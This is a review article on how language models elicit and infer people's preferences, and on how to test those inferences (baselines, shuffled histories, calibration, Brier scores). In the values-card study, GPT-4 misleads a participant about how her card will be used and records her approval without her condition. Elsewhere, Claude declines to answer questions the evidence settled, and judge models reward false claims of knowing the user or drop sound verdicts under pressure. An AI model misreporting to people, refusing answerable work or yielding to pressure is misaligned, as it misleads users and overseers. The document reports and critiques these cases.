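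Corrections can also be informative. In three of the four groups that edited the software's inferences, the edits made its predictions more accurate once the researchers had tuned the settings. They helped most after the first few choices, when the software had little else to learn from. Some of the gain may have come from the calculation rather than the human edits, since the suggestions were based on the same choices. The study had no group in which the software accepted every suggestion automatically, so it is unclear how much the human edits contributed.

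A profile usually mixes explanations of a person's behaviour with statements of what they want. "Ana skipped that story because it was alarmist" is a claim about what caused her behaviour, and she can be as wrong about it as the shoppers were about the stockings. "Ana wants fewer alarmist stories" is partly a decision about what her feed should do. That decision is hers, and no prediction of her clicks can override it, even if she clicks on every alarmist story she sees.

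A test that scores profiles only by her clicks would count her decision as an error. Something similar could explain the film result. People may have kept inferences that described the viewer they would like to be, such as someone who loves emotional depth, but still chosen action films. Or they may simply have been wrong about their own taste. Twenty choices in a ten-minute session aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. It would help to follow the same viewers for a few months and ask which films they were glad to have watched.

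## Elicitation systems tried with people

In an elicitation system, a language model may ask questions, infer preferences, put them into words or make decisions. The system can work well even if the model does one of these jobs badly. For example, good questions can make up for weak inference, and users may approve a summary that doesn't predict their choices. So it matters which jobs the model does in each system and which of them the researchers tested.

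### Five-minute interviews with GPT-4

Much of this work goes back to GATE (generative active task elicitation), a method Li and colleagues introduced in 2023. GPT-4 questions a person for up to five minutes, then reads the transcript and predicts the person's decisions. The researchers tried three versions, in which GPT-4 asked yes-or-no questions, asked open-ended questions, or invented cases for the person to judge, such as a made-up article.

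The method was tested on 388 people in three tasks: predicting which news articles someone would read, when they think it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings they would accept as email addresses. For comparison, some participants instead wrote a paragraph about their preferences. In the news task, two more groups labelled real articles as interesting or not. Everyone then judged a set of held-out cases.

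The main score was the probability that GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answer. If GPT-4 put the chance that Ana would read an article at 80%, it scored 0.8 if she said yes and 0.2 if she said no. The researchers tracked how far this score rose above its pre-interview level, minute by minute, and measured the area under the curve. This measure favors interviews that raise the score sooner. If one five-minute interview raises the score steadily by 0.10 in the first minute and then holds it there, its area is 0.45. If another takes all five minutes to rise steadily by the same amount, its area is 0.25.

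By this measure, interviews improved GPT-4's predictions in all three tasks, but in the email-address task only the invented cases gave a statistically significant gain. Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than people's own paragraphs in every task, though the difference wasn't always significant. In the news task, open-ended questions did significantly better than either kind of labelling.

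Part of the gain may come from GPT-4 making more confident predictions rather than knowing more about people's preferences. Suppose Ana would read 70% of articles about schools. If GPT-4 gives each one a 70% chance, its average score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If it gives each one a 100% chance, its average score is 0.70, although it has learned nothing about which ones she would read. Li and colleagues also used a measure that depends only on whether GPT-4 ranked the cases people accepted above those they rejected, not on its overall confidence. The interviews still generally scored higher, but the gains were smaller, particularly for open-ended questions, and varied too much to support many firm conclusions.

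The evidence that interviews save effort is clearer. People generally found them no more mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less so. The paragraphs also left out more than their writers realised. In the news task, people rated how well they had covered their preferences at 5.3 out of 7 on average, but this fell to 3.9 after they saw the test articles. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu.

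An interview might also change what people want. To check, the researchers compared how often people said yes to each test case after an interview and after writing a paragraph, and found no clear difference. Interviews therefore probably didn't shift everyone's answers in the same direction, but they could have moved some people one way and others the opposite way.

GATE needed GPT-4 both to ask useful questions and to draw the right conclusions from the answers, so its success is some evidence that GPT-4 can do both. It did not test whether GPT-4 could explain anyone's preferences, because GPT-4 made its predictions from the full transcript and never had to write a description.

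### Leaving the inference to other software

Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, gave the model a smaller role. Their system, OPEN, works like this for news articles:

1. GPT-4 lists ten features that might matter to readers, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance.
2. Ordinary software represents a reader's taste as a weight on each feature. It starts with many possible sets of weights, which vary most on the features that GPT-4 ranked highest.
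3. The software considers questions that compare two options with two features each, and picks the most informative one.
4. GPT-4 puts that question into plain words and invents an example article for each option.
5. The reader chooses, and the software favours the sets of weights that made this choice likely, using the Bradley–Terry formula.
6. To predict a choice between real articles, GPT-4 rates each article on the ten features and the software calculates which one the reader would prefer.

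In the third step, the software picks the question q with the largest *expected information gain*:

EIG(q) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | answer to q)]

θ is the reader's weights, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The formula subtracts the uncertainty expected to remain after the answer. Suppose the software assigns equal probability to Ana being each of four kinds of reader, which is 2 bits of uncertainty, and readers of the same kind always give the same answer to a given question.

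| Invented question | How the four kinds of reader would answer | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Real news or fabricated news? | All choose real news | 0 bits |
| Science or football? | Three choose science, one football | 0.81 bits |
| Local or foreign news? | Two choose each | 1 bit |

Whatever Ana answers, the question about foreign news rules out half the possibilities.

About 40 people tried each version of the system. They answered questions for five minutes and then chose between articles in 15 held-out pairs from the *New York Times*. The score was again improvement over time, but in accuracy. Given the same questions and answers, the software's predictions improved more than GPT-4's. The software's questions also worked better than comparisons chosen by GPT-4. Results were much worse when participants had to interpret the software's raw lists of features without GPT-4's wording.

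The comparison between the two predictors may be unfair to GPT-4, because the score measures only improvement. The software's starting weights average zero, so its first predictions are close to random. GPT-4 can base its first predictions on what most readers like, which leaves it less room to improve. Comparing final accuracies would better show which method best predicts the reader's preferences.

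OPEN still relies on a much weaker assumption about the language model than GATE does. GPT-4 has to know which features usually matter to readers, write clear questions and recognise the features in an article, but it no longer has to infer what Ana wants. Anyone can check whether the questions are clear and the features correctly recognised without knowing anything about Ana.

The method is limited by its list of features. If the list covers only topics and Ana objects to an alarmist tone, no sequence of questions will reveal that. Because many of the political articles are alarmist, the software might infer that she dislikes politics.

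Participants' impressions were a poor guide to how well each version worked. When GPT-4 chose the comparisons, people first felt the questions had covered their preferences well, but their ratings fell sharply after they saw the test articles. The predictions were no more accurate than with other methods.

GPT-4 is now an old model, but Arcanjo and colleagues' 2026 results on real choices also support leaving the updating to other software. Newer models don't seem to have made interviews much more informative, since Park and colleagues' predictions improved only slightly from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5.5.

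### Writing down a person's values

Other projects use interviews to decide how an AI system should treat everyone, so researchers need a description that other people can read and discuss. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024), GPT-4 interviewed 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and politics. Each person discussed how ChatGPT should answer a difficult question, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion.

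GPT-4 then wrote a *values card*, which lists what the person pays attention to when making this kind of choice. The card is meant to be more specific than a word like "honesty", since one honest person may attend to how strong the evidence is and another to how a listener could misunderstand. People could ask for changes until they were satisfied. If the card closely matched an existing one, the system showed them the existing card instead and asked whether it represented them.

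To combine the cards, the researchers had GPT-4 write short stories about people who moved from one value to another, and asked participants whether each character had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers added an arrow between the two cards. The resulting *moral graph* had 85 values and 100 arrows.

The researchers evaluated the trial by asking participants afterwards whether they endorsed the results. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair place. The trial doesn't show that the cards were accurate, because people readily agree with descriptions that are vague or wrong, and nobody used the cards to predict which of two ChatGPT answers a participant would prefer.

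A transcript in the paper shows that a recorded approval can leave out a participant's reservations. A Christian participant opposed abortion on religious grounds, and GPT-4 wrote a card saying that ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. She agreed, but only for Christians, because encouraging someone to follow another faith would violate her own. GPT-4 told her that the card wouldn't guide conversations with all users and asked again. She said no, and after a further explanation she said, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." GPT-4 thanked her for submitting her value, which went into the shared graph, but the card in the paper doesn't include her condition.

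GPT-4's reassurance was also misleading, because the graph is meant to guide a model that many people use. A participant who accepts a card because of a false statement about its use has not endorsed how it will actually be used.

Klingefjord and colleagues also report that participants picked cards written for a different question about as often as cards written for their own question (38.3% and 38.2% of the time). They take this as evidence that the values apply to new situations, but it could also mean that the cards are general enough to suit almost any question. Software had also selected the cards to resemble each participant's own, which would make them easier to accept.

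A good story may also have swayed some participants, because the researchers told GPT-4 to make each change of value look like a plausible gain in wisdom. The researchers acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the graph in this way.

Endorsement is a more suitable test here than for a news feed, because one aim was to produce values that people would accept as a legitimate guide for AI. But people can only do that if they understand what they are approving.

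### Predicting agreement with new statements

A written opinion can also be tested on people who had no part in writing it. In *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023), a system summarises many people's views in a few statements, each meant to represent an equal share of them. In a 2024 version that used GPT-4o, 100 US residents wrote about abortion and rated how well five sample statements captured their view, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally").

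In this system, GPT-4o writes new statements and predicts how each person would rate them. The researchers first proved what the system would guarantee if GPT-4o did both perfectly. With 100 people and five statements, each statement has to represent 20 people. If a group of 20 or more would all rate some possible statement at, say, 5 or higher, then at least one member of the group is guaranteed to be matched to a statement they rate that highly.

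The system builds its list in rounds:

1. Software groups people with similar views, and GPT-4o writes a statement for each group.
2. GPT-4o predicts how everyone who is not yet represented would rate each statement.
3. The system keeps the statement whose twentieth-highest predicted rating is the best.
4. It matches that statement to the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings, sets them aside and starts the next round.

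The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the predictions, so the researchers tested that separately. They hid one of a person's five ratings and gave GPT-4o the other four, with the person's reasons and written views. Across 500 tests, its predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. When two ratings differed, it correctly predicted which was higher 86.7% of the time.

A model could do well on that second test by knowing which statements are popular. The researchers also compared different people's ratings of the same statement, where a guess based on popularity would be the same for everyone and would score 50%. GPT-4o was right 83.3% of the time, so it had learned something about individuals.

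How much GPT-4o had learned is less clear. Opinions on abortion are polarised, so it could probably get many of these comparisons right just by knowing which side someone is on. A simple program given only the other four ratings would be a useful baseline. If that program did nearly as well, the results would be little evidence that GPT-4o had learned much by interpreting what people wrote.

The researchers then asked a new sample of 100 people to rate the five statements, along with five that GPT-4o had written from all the responses in one step and without the predictions. For each set, they matched 20 people to each statement to give the highest average rating.

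| Result in the new sample | Full system | Single request to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of a person's matched statement | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| People rating it "excellently" or "exceptionally" | 84 | 78 |
| People rating it below "well" | 1 | 3 |

This is better evidence than asking people to approve their own summaries, because the new participants had no stake in the text. But it doesn't show that GPT-4o understood each of them, because the matching used their real ratings, so most people got one of the statements they liked best. The single request did nearly as well, which suggests that much of the success came from writing a good range of opinions. That requires knowing what people in general think about abortion, which GPT-4o could get from the responses or its training, and very little inference about individuals.

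A follow-up, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), developed the approach into PROSE, a system that still relies on a model both to write statements and to predict people's agreement with them.

### Comparing a rulebook with public opinion

The largest of these projects depended least on inference about individuals. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained the rankings. GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same responses by applying the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time on average. Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of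 pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

This test used real judgements, but GPT-5 was applying the Spec and was given no information about the person whose ranking it was compared with. As OpenAI notes, the model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec. Researchers could estimate how much by having GPT-5 rank the responses without the Spec. They would also need to know how often participants agreed with each other, since no single ranking can match people who disagree.

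OpenAI then used the disagreements to propose changes to the Spec. This step did require a model to infer what people wanted. In an automated procedure, a model read the rankings and reasons, suggested changes, and kept those that brought GPT-5's rankings closer to the participants'. In a second procedure, a researcher suggested the changes, and a model judged whether the participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed that people would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated procedure missed this.

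OpenAI adopted some of the proposals without asking participants whether the final versions reflected their views. A change can bring the rankings closer together for a reason participants would reject, so the improved agreement doesn't replace asking them.

### When a model acts on a profile

A system may also have to act on the preferences a person has, once it has described them. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, October 2026) tested whether models do this faithfully. The study involved no human users. The researchers wrote 24 preference profiles, such as caring only about the environment, and gave them to three open models with 27 to 31 billion parameters, which then played three games with a scripted partner. In one game the models could contribute to a public good, in another they had to contribute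 enough to avoid a shared loss, and in the third they drew on a shared resource that could run out.

The researchers worked backwards from each model's choices to the preferences that would best explain them. Leaving out a constant, they assumed that the model valued an outcome as

U = m·[(1 − a)·X + a·Y] − e·|X − Y| + v·E

Here X is the model's own earnings, Y is its partner's and E is the effect on the environment. The model gives weights m, e and v to money, equality and the environment, and a is the share of the money weight that goes to the partner's earnings. The method also allowed for mistakes, such as failing to plan ahead, so that it wouldn't treat every bad move as a preference.

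The researchers also gave the models 15 ordinary preference tests, in which they chose between fixed options and the outcomes didn't depend on anyone else's decisions. The second column below shows the correlation between the inferred and intended weights, where 1 is perfect. The third shows the inferred environmental weight for the profile based only on the environment, which should be 1.

| Setting | Correlation with the intended weights | Weight on the environment (intended: 1) |
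|---|---|---|
| Public good | 0.89 | 0.879 |
| Shared loss | 0.92 | 0.985 |
| Shared resource | 0.87 | 0.423 |
| Preference tests outside the games | 0.83 | 0.945 |

The models broadly followed their profiles but often got the balance wrong. In the games, the average weight on money was 0.47 for profiles meant to give it a third of the weight and 0.48 for profiles meant to give it half. This may be partly because the instructions described the priorities in words, without numbers. The low environmental weight in the resource game may be partly a measurement problem, because using less of the resource can also raise a player's earnings, which makes the two motives hard to tell apart.

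But the departures were partly systematic, since the inferred weights predicted new choices in the same game better than the intended weights did. Weights inferred from one game also generally predicted choices in another at least as well as the assumption that the model would follow its profile perfectly.

Without any profile, all three models gave their partner's earnings about as much weight as their own in the tests, but almost none in any of the games. Their answers to simple preference questions were therefore a poor guide to what they did when their decisions affected another player's decisions.

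Suppose Ana shares a well with her neighbours and an AI agent negotiates her share of the water. She tells it that she cares more about preserving the well than about saving money, and it answers correctly when she tests it on a few simple choices. It might still take more water than she would want when it negotiates with the neighbours' agents. Its profile of her preferences would be correct, so asking her to approve it again wouldn't reveal the problem. To find it, she would have to see what the agent did in trial negotiations.

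Abels and colleagues used only one wording for each profile and told the models how their partner would behave. Stronger models might follow a profile more closely, and unpredictable partners might make the profile harder to follow.

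## How to verify the capacity before relying on it

A company can't determine from published studies whether its own system infers its users' preferences well, so it has to run its own test. Results differ between models, topics and kinds of people, and even an accurate profile may not lead to good decisions. The steps below are in roughly the order a team building Ana's news feed might take them.

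### Choosing a target and collecting choices

The team should first write down what the model has to get right. An editor laying out a front page needs to know only what share of readers will open each story. Ana's feed needs predictions about Ana herself, and correct reasons for her preferences if it has to sort kinds of stories she has never judged. The team must also decide whether to predict what she clicks on or what she will later be glad she read.

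The team then collects choices of that kind and withholds some of them from the model and from every source of its information, including any software that prepares the user's history. JARVIS-Bench only partly met this requirement, because its synthetic diary events drew on the answers that models had to predict.

The team should ask some questions twice to estimate the retest ceiling. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,058 Americans in three weekly rounds and repeated 88 of the questions about two weeks later. Participants saw the same version of each repeated experiment both times, so differences in wording could not explain changes in their answers. On a measure that gave partial credit for near misses, people scored 81.7% at matching their own earlier answers. GPT-4.1 mini, given their other answers, scored 71.7%, and random guessing scored 59.2%.

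Random guessing is the wrong baseline for judging the model, although the model seems to have closed more than half of the gap between guessing and the ceiling. Peng and colleagues later asked people from the same group new questions and compared several predictors.

| What the predictor knew about the person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 62.9% |
| Nothing, but a language model answered | 73.4% |
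| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 74.8% |

Most of the improvement over random guessing required no information about the individual, and the difference between the last two rows was not statistically significant.

### A worked calculation

Suppose that always guessing the popular choice is right for 60% of Ana's held-out choices, the model is right for 70%, and Ana repeats 80% of her own answers. The model's share of the available gain is

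(70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 1/2

A lucky run could produce the same figures. The number of independent choices needed to tell 70% from a fixed 60% is

n = [(1.96·√(0.6·0.4) + 0.84·√(0.7·0.3)) / (0.7 − 0.6)]² ≈ 181

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, counting errors in both directions. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real ten-point gain. The square roots measure how much the result of a single choice varies. At ten seconds a choice, Ana would need half an hour. Detecting a five-point gain would take about 740 choices, or two hours.

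Even then, the team would have a much clearer answer on whether the model beats the baseline than on by how much. With 180 choices, the 95% margin of error around a score of 70% is nearly seven points each way. Even if the baseline and the ceiling were known exactly, the model could have closed anywhere from about a sixth to five sixths of the gap between them.

In practice, the baseline's accuracy is also an estimate, because the team measures it on the same choices. If exactly one of the model and the baseline is right on 30% of the choices, a test that compares them choice by choice needs about 230 choices.

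The team could spread the choices over many readers, but one reader's choices are not independent. *A Controlled Audit of Personal AI Memory for Rating Prediction* (Gupta, 2026) therefore treats each user, not each rating, as one observation. Suppose each reader makes 20 choices, and the model's success on one of a reader's choices has a correlation of 0.1 with its success on another. The usual correction multiplies the required number of choices by 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the team would need about 525 choices from 27 readers.

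### Giving the model someone else's history

To check that the gain comes from knowing Ana, the team can replace her history with another reader's and see how much accuracy falls. The choice of replacement matters a lot. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) had a small language model sort news articles into 15 categories using six earlier articles from the same user. They then changed the six articles.

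| History | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| Other users' articles, matched by category and similar in content | 78.4% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |
| None, in a model trained to use one | 74.5% |
| None, in a model trained without one | 77.1% |

The model scored about ten points higher with the user's own history than with a random one. But the random history was worse than none, so much of that difference came from the harm done by irrelevant articles. The gain over a model trained to work without any history was only 2.3 points. For users not in the training data, using their own history instead of a similar user's added 0.65 points, which could easily be chance. Sorting articles is a different task from predicting what someone wants, so the exact figures won't carry over to Ana's feed. But if the team replaced her school stories with a football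 fan's reading, it could also mistake the harm from irrelevant articles for a benefit of her own history.

A better replacement would come from someone who also reads about schools but doesn't mind an alarmist tone. Picking such matches can go wrong, and *Less Is Personal* (2026) checks whether its matching procedure alone could create an apparent personal effect.

The team should also vary how much history the model gets. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) compared predictions based on a person's own past judgements with predictions based on other people's. Using the person's own judgements gave a negligible advantage with one example, but the advantage grew with more examples. It was positive for 20 of 21 people for judgements of helpfulness and 15 of 21 for harmlessness. These results are better evidence of personal inference than a single average, because extra examples from anyone would have taught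 the model the task.

Gupta used another control, which keeps the user's history but shuffles the ratings within it. If Ana gave five stars to a story on budgets and one star to a story on football, the shuffled history might reverse them. It still shows whether she rates harshly or generously, but no longer shows what she likes. On a set of coat ratings from 1 to 5, the average error of a small Qwen model was 1.69 with no history, 1.22 with shuffled ratings and 1.07 with the correct ones, so about three quarters of the improvement remained after shuffling. Predicting each person's median rating gave an error of 0.92, lower than Qwen's error with the correct history. The larger Phi-4 had an error of 0.91 with the correct history, and shuffling increased its error more.

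Gupta's results also suggest testing the history in the exact form the product will use. When a memory program condensed the coat ratings into notes, both models predicted better than with no history but worse than with the original ratings. A team that compared the notes only with no history would not have seen that condensing the ratings made the predictions worse.

### Readers who don't fit their type

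A model can pass all these comparisons by recognising what kind of reader Ana is. To test whether it can learn a taste that doesn't fit her type, the team needs preferences that no stereotype predicts. Spohn and colleagues created such preferences in Arbitrary Preference Mappings by linking them at random to how users write. But a system had to learn those links from thousands of other users' reactions before it could infer a user's preferences from their messages. The team could instead give simulated readers random tastes in length, tone and topic, and show the model each reader's choices. A good model should then learn, for example, that one reader wants long, alarmist stories about gardening.

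Simulated readers choose more consistently than people do, so the team should also look at real choices that go against the majority. The two hypothetical models below each correctly predict 70% of readers' choices between two stories.

| Predictor | Choices that match the majority (60% of the total) | Choices that go against it (40%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the popular story | 100% | 0% | 60% |
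| Model A | 90% | 40% | 70% |
| Model B | 75% | 62.5% | 70% |

Model B is much better at detecting when a reader's choice differs from the majority's but makes more mistakes about ordinary choices, and the overall score doesn't reflect this difference.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4 and three open models could use people's Facebook posts to fill in a personality questionnaire as each person would. The models did better for people near the middle of each scale. For people with very high or low scores, they often gave answers near the centre, or did well at one end of the scale and badly at the other. These models are old, but checking for this failure is just as useful with new ones.

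### Confidence and declining to guess

Ana should want to read about 80% of the stories that a model gives an 80% chance of interesting her. To check this, the team can group predictions by their stated probability and compare each group with her choices. The team also needs a score that doesn't reward exaggerated probabilities, unlike the main measure in the GATE interviews. The Brier score, for which lower is better, meets this need by averaging the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. If Ana reads 70% of stories about schools, a model that gives each one a 70% chance scores 0.21, while a model that gives each one a 100% chance scores 0.30.

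Sometimes the evidence doesn't support any guess. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave people's rankings of items to four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and asked questions that the rankings sometimes couldn't settle. For instance, a ranking of single items doesn't determine whether someone would prefer their favourite item alone or twenty items they like less. The models nearly always chose the bundle with the favourite and rarely mentioned that this was an assumption.

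Offering the answer "there is not enough information to decide" helped Gemini 2.5 Pro recognise some unsettled questions, but it also led Claude to pick that answer when the rankings did settle the question. The team should therefore include both settled and unsettled questions, and count needless refusals as well as unjustified guesses. Choices that Ana reversed on the retest would make good unsettled questions, as would stories where her record fits two explanations equally well.

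A model that abstains sensibly can be more useful than its accuracy suggests. Suppose it answers half of Ana's questions and gets 80% of those right. For the other half, the feed uses the popular choice, which is right 60% of the time. Overall accuracy is still 70%, but the team knows which half of the predictions is more reliable.

### How average accuracy hides failure

An experiment by Wu shows that a lot can change while an accuracy score barely does. Wu took about 160,000 pairs of AI responses, each labelled with the response a person preferred, and swapped the labels on up to half of the pairs. Wu then trained reward models of two sizes on this data and tested them on correctly labelled pairs.

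With 10% of the labels swapped, the smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points, but its predictions changed on about 11% of the test pairs. Roughly 6% went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, so the changes almost cancelled out. Some predictions might have changed in any retraining, but the average accuracy would have hidden those changes too. If the pairs had been readers' choices, some readers would have received noticeably worse predictions while the overall score hardly changed.

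The average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses was more sensitive, halving when 16% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Part of that drop is reasonable. If people favour a response by 80 to 20, swapping 22% of the labels turns the recorded split into about 67 to 33. An ideal model would then halve its score gap but still rank the two responses correctly.

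The effect of errors also depends on which comparisons they fall in. Wu swapped 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the clearest winners or the closest pairs. The smaller model changed 23% of its verdicts when the clearest pairs were swapped and 40% when the closest pairs were. Real errors may well be concentrated in close comparisons, where people's preferences are weakest, so the team should report accuracy on those separately.

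Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of N responses, a more realistic test than comparing two. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 candidates. Each reward model picked the candidate it scored highest from sets of 1 to 64, and a reward model trained on the correct labels scored the picks. The more labels Wu had swapped, the less the picks improved as the sets grew. With 50% of the labels swapped, the picks were no better than random. The corrupted models' own scores for their picks still rose as the sets grew.

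Those rising scores aren't evidence of success, because the highest of 64 random numbers is usually higher than the highest of two. Testing accuracy on pairs would have caught the most extreme case, since a model trained with half its labels swapped also falls to chance there, but it would be less informative about milder cases. Ana's feed picks a handful of posts from thousands, so she should judge both the posts at the top of the feed and randomly chosen pairs.

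### Testing an explanation

If Ana avoids alarmist stories, as the model claims, changing the tone of a story should change her choice. The team can make a story she rejected calmer and one she accepted more alarmist, keeping the facts and the length the same. Different readers who share her supposed preference can judge the two versions, or Ana can judge edited stories she hasn't seen before.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated this test for explanations of a reward model, which can score edited text as often as needed. GPT-4o described features that might explain why the reward model preferred one response to another. Its descriptions predicted the preferred response about 75% of the time. But only 36% of the features passed the editing test, which required that adding the feature to the worse response raise its score and that removing it from the better one lower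 its score. A small model trained on the results of such tests predicted the preferred response 92% of the time, and 48% of its features passed. Some features may have failed because the edits were clumsy, but the gap is too large for a team to treat good prediction as proof of a good explanation.

The team should also tell a second model what Ana chose and ask it to explain her choices. If its explanations predict her reactions to edited articles as well as the original ones do, the original explanations deserve no special credit. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, made a similar comparison for models' explanations of their own answers. Other models tried to predict how each model would answer a slightly changed question, with and without its explanation. The explanations removed 11–37% of the prediction errors. They helped more than explanations written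 by outside models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger.

This is encouraging for models' explanations of themselves, but a model has no such inside access to Ana. The result also may not hold for every kind of self-explanation. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) looked at odd behaviour and mistakes, and found that ordinary explanations did not help five models make better predictions. Explanations from specially trained models helped the weaker predictors and misled the stronger ones.

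Asking for an explanation can also change the prediction. In a housing experiment described in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), asking models to give a reason before answering changed between a fifth and more than a third of the main choices. The team should therefore test the model with the same instructions, in the same order, that the finished product will use.

### Wang's four requirements

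Wang proposes a general standard for deciding when a model has explained a human decision. It has four requirements:

1. **State the target.** The account must say what it is about, such as a preference, a rule of thumb, what the person noticed, or the effect of the situation. "Ana cares about tone" and "Ana read only the headline" are different claims.
2. **Rule out weaker rivals.** The evidence should separate the account from what a mere storyteller could produce. Rivals include a model that predicts well and adds a story afterwards, one that recites textbook psychology, and one that writes whatever a judge finds most plausible.
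3. **Use evidence that suits the target.** Eye movements may help with a claim about attention but not with one about moral values. When experiments are impossible, a natural change in circumstances may help.
4. **Limit the claim.** Success with Ana's choice of news stories doesn't show that the model can explain how she votes, or how other people choose news.

Wang doesn't set a pass mark, because no single measure would suit every target. A useful first check is whether the model can recover a rule that the experimenters wrote to determine a simulated person's choices.

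Wang considers four objections. One is that accurate prediction is a major achievement in itself, and often more useful than a less accurate theory. Wang agrees but would call it prediction rather than explanation. Another is that a reason counts as an explanation if it helps someone understand or challenge a decision. Wang accepts this standard for communication, but does not accept such a reason as evidence of what caused the decision.

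A third objection is that people's accounts of their own choices are unreliable too, so holding models to a higher standard is unfair. Wang replies that psychologists don't take those accounts at face value either. This is a good answer for claims about causes, though Ana still has the final say on what her feed should do. The last objection is that models may already explain decisions in limited settings, for example as part of a formal model of cognition. Wang allows for this if the evidence meets the standard in that setting.

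### Model judges, familiar questions and updates

Teams often use a second model to grade descriptions because human judges are slow and expensive, but earlier experiments give reasons for caution. A judge model rated answers that falsely implied knowledge of the user as more personalised than ordinary answers, and most models in Wu's swap experiments changed a sound verdict under mild pressure.

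A model given a description to help it predict choices may ignore the description. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked models to predict how a text classifier would label new examples, with and without explanations of how the classifier worked. On several datasets, the models scored above 70% with no explanation, and explanations added little because the models were mostly classifying the texts themselves. When the researchers replaced the category names with codes such as "Class 1", the best-scoring "explanation" was one that only revealed which code stood for which category.

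Similarly, a second model may correctly predict that Ana will skip a story because most people would, or because the description mentions that very story. The team should run the test with no description, with another reader's description, and with one that deliberately gives away some answers. If the last produces the best predictions, the test rewards descriptions that leak answers. Poché and colleagues also recommend including extra cases in which the classifier was wrong, which for Ana means extra choices that a sensible stranger would not expect.

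Familiar questions are also a problem because a model may have seen the test or its results in training. Toubia and colleagues included a classic experiment in which an irrelevant number influences people's guesses about how many African countries belong to the United Nations. The models imitating those people gave the correct answer (54) 98.8% of the time, so the irrelevant number had no effect. A model can also look better than it is by recalling from published results how people usually respond. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) acknowledges that its analysis did not check for overlap with training data. The safest test uses new questions, or stories published after the model's training data ends.

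The team has to repeat the test whenever the model changes. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested whether models reproduced 16 effects found in Toubia and colleagues' human data. DeepSeek V3.1 reproduced 7 and the newer V4-Flash reproduced 11, but V4-Flash was slightly less accurate at predicting individual answers. An update can therefore improve one capacity and weaken another. The team should set aside some choices for these retests, because choices repeatedly used for tuning can no longer serve as a check. It should also collect new choices periodically, because Ana's preferences change too.

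### Matching the evidence to the use

Few systems need every test. The required evidence depends on what happens when the model is wrong and whether anyone will notice.

| Use | Likely harm from an error | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting questions | A wasted question or a missed topic | The questions improve predictions more than a fixed list does in the same time |
| Drafting a summary for the user to correct | A false statement that the user overlooks | The summary predicts new choices better than no summary or another person's, and users catch mistakes in it |
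| Deciding for the user | A bad decision that nobody sees | All the tests above, on new users, plus a review of trial decisions |

To test the model's suggested questions, the team can randomly assign readers to answer either those questions or a standard list, then use the same software to predict the readers' choices from their answers. The model doesn't have to infer anything about Ana for this use, so its explanations don't need testing.

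The accuracy of a draft summary depends on Ana's corrections, and people often miss errors. The team could insert a false statement into some summaries and count how many readers remove it. Afterward, the team should tell readers which statement was false and delete it, because people can come to hold a preference that someone has wrongly attributed to them. If few readers notice the false statement, their approval is not a safeguard, and the team needs the same evidence for the summaries as for a system that decides for readers.

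When the model decides, the cost of a mistake sets how sure it must be. Suppose that wrongly hiding a story is four times as bad for Ana as correctly hiding one is good. The feed should hide a story only if the probability p that she doesn't want it satisfies

p × 1 > (1 − p) × 4

so p must be above 80%. A model that is right 70% of the time overall can still do this job, provided its probabilities are accurate and it leaves the other stories alone. If the same model could cancel her newspaper subscription, and a wrong cancellation were fifty times as bad as a right one was good, it would need to be more than 98% sure. A test with 180 choices could not establish that, so the system should ask her.
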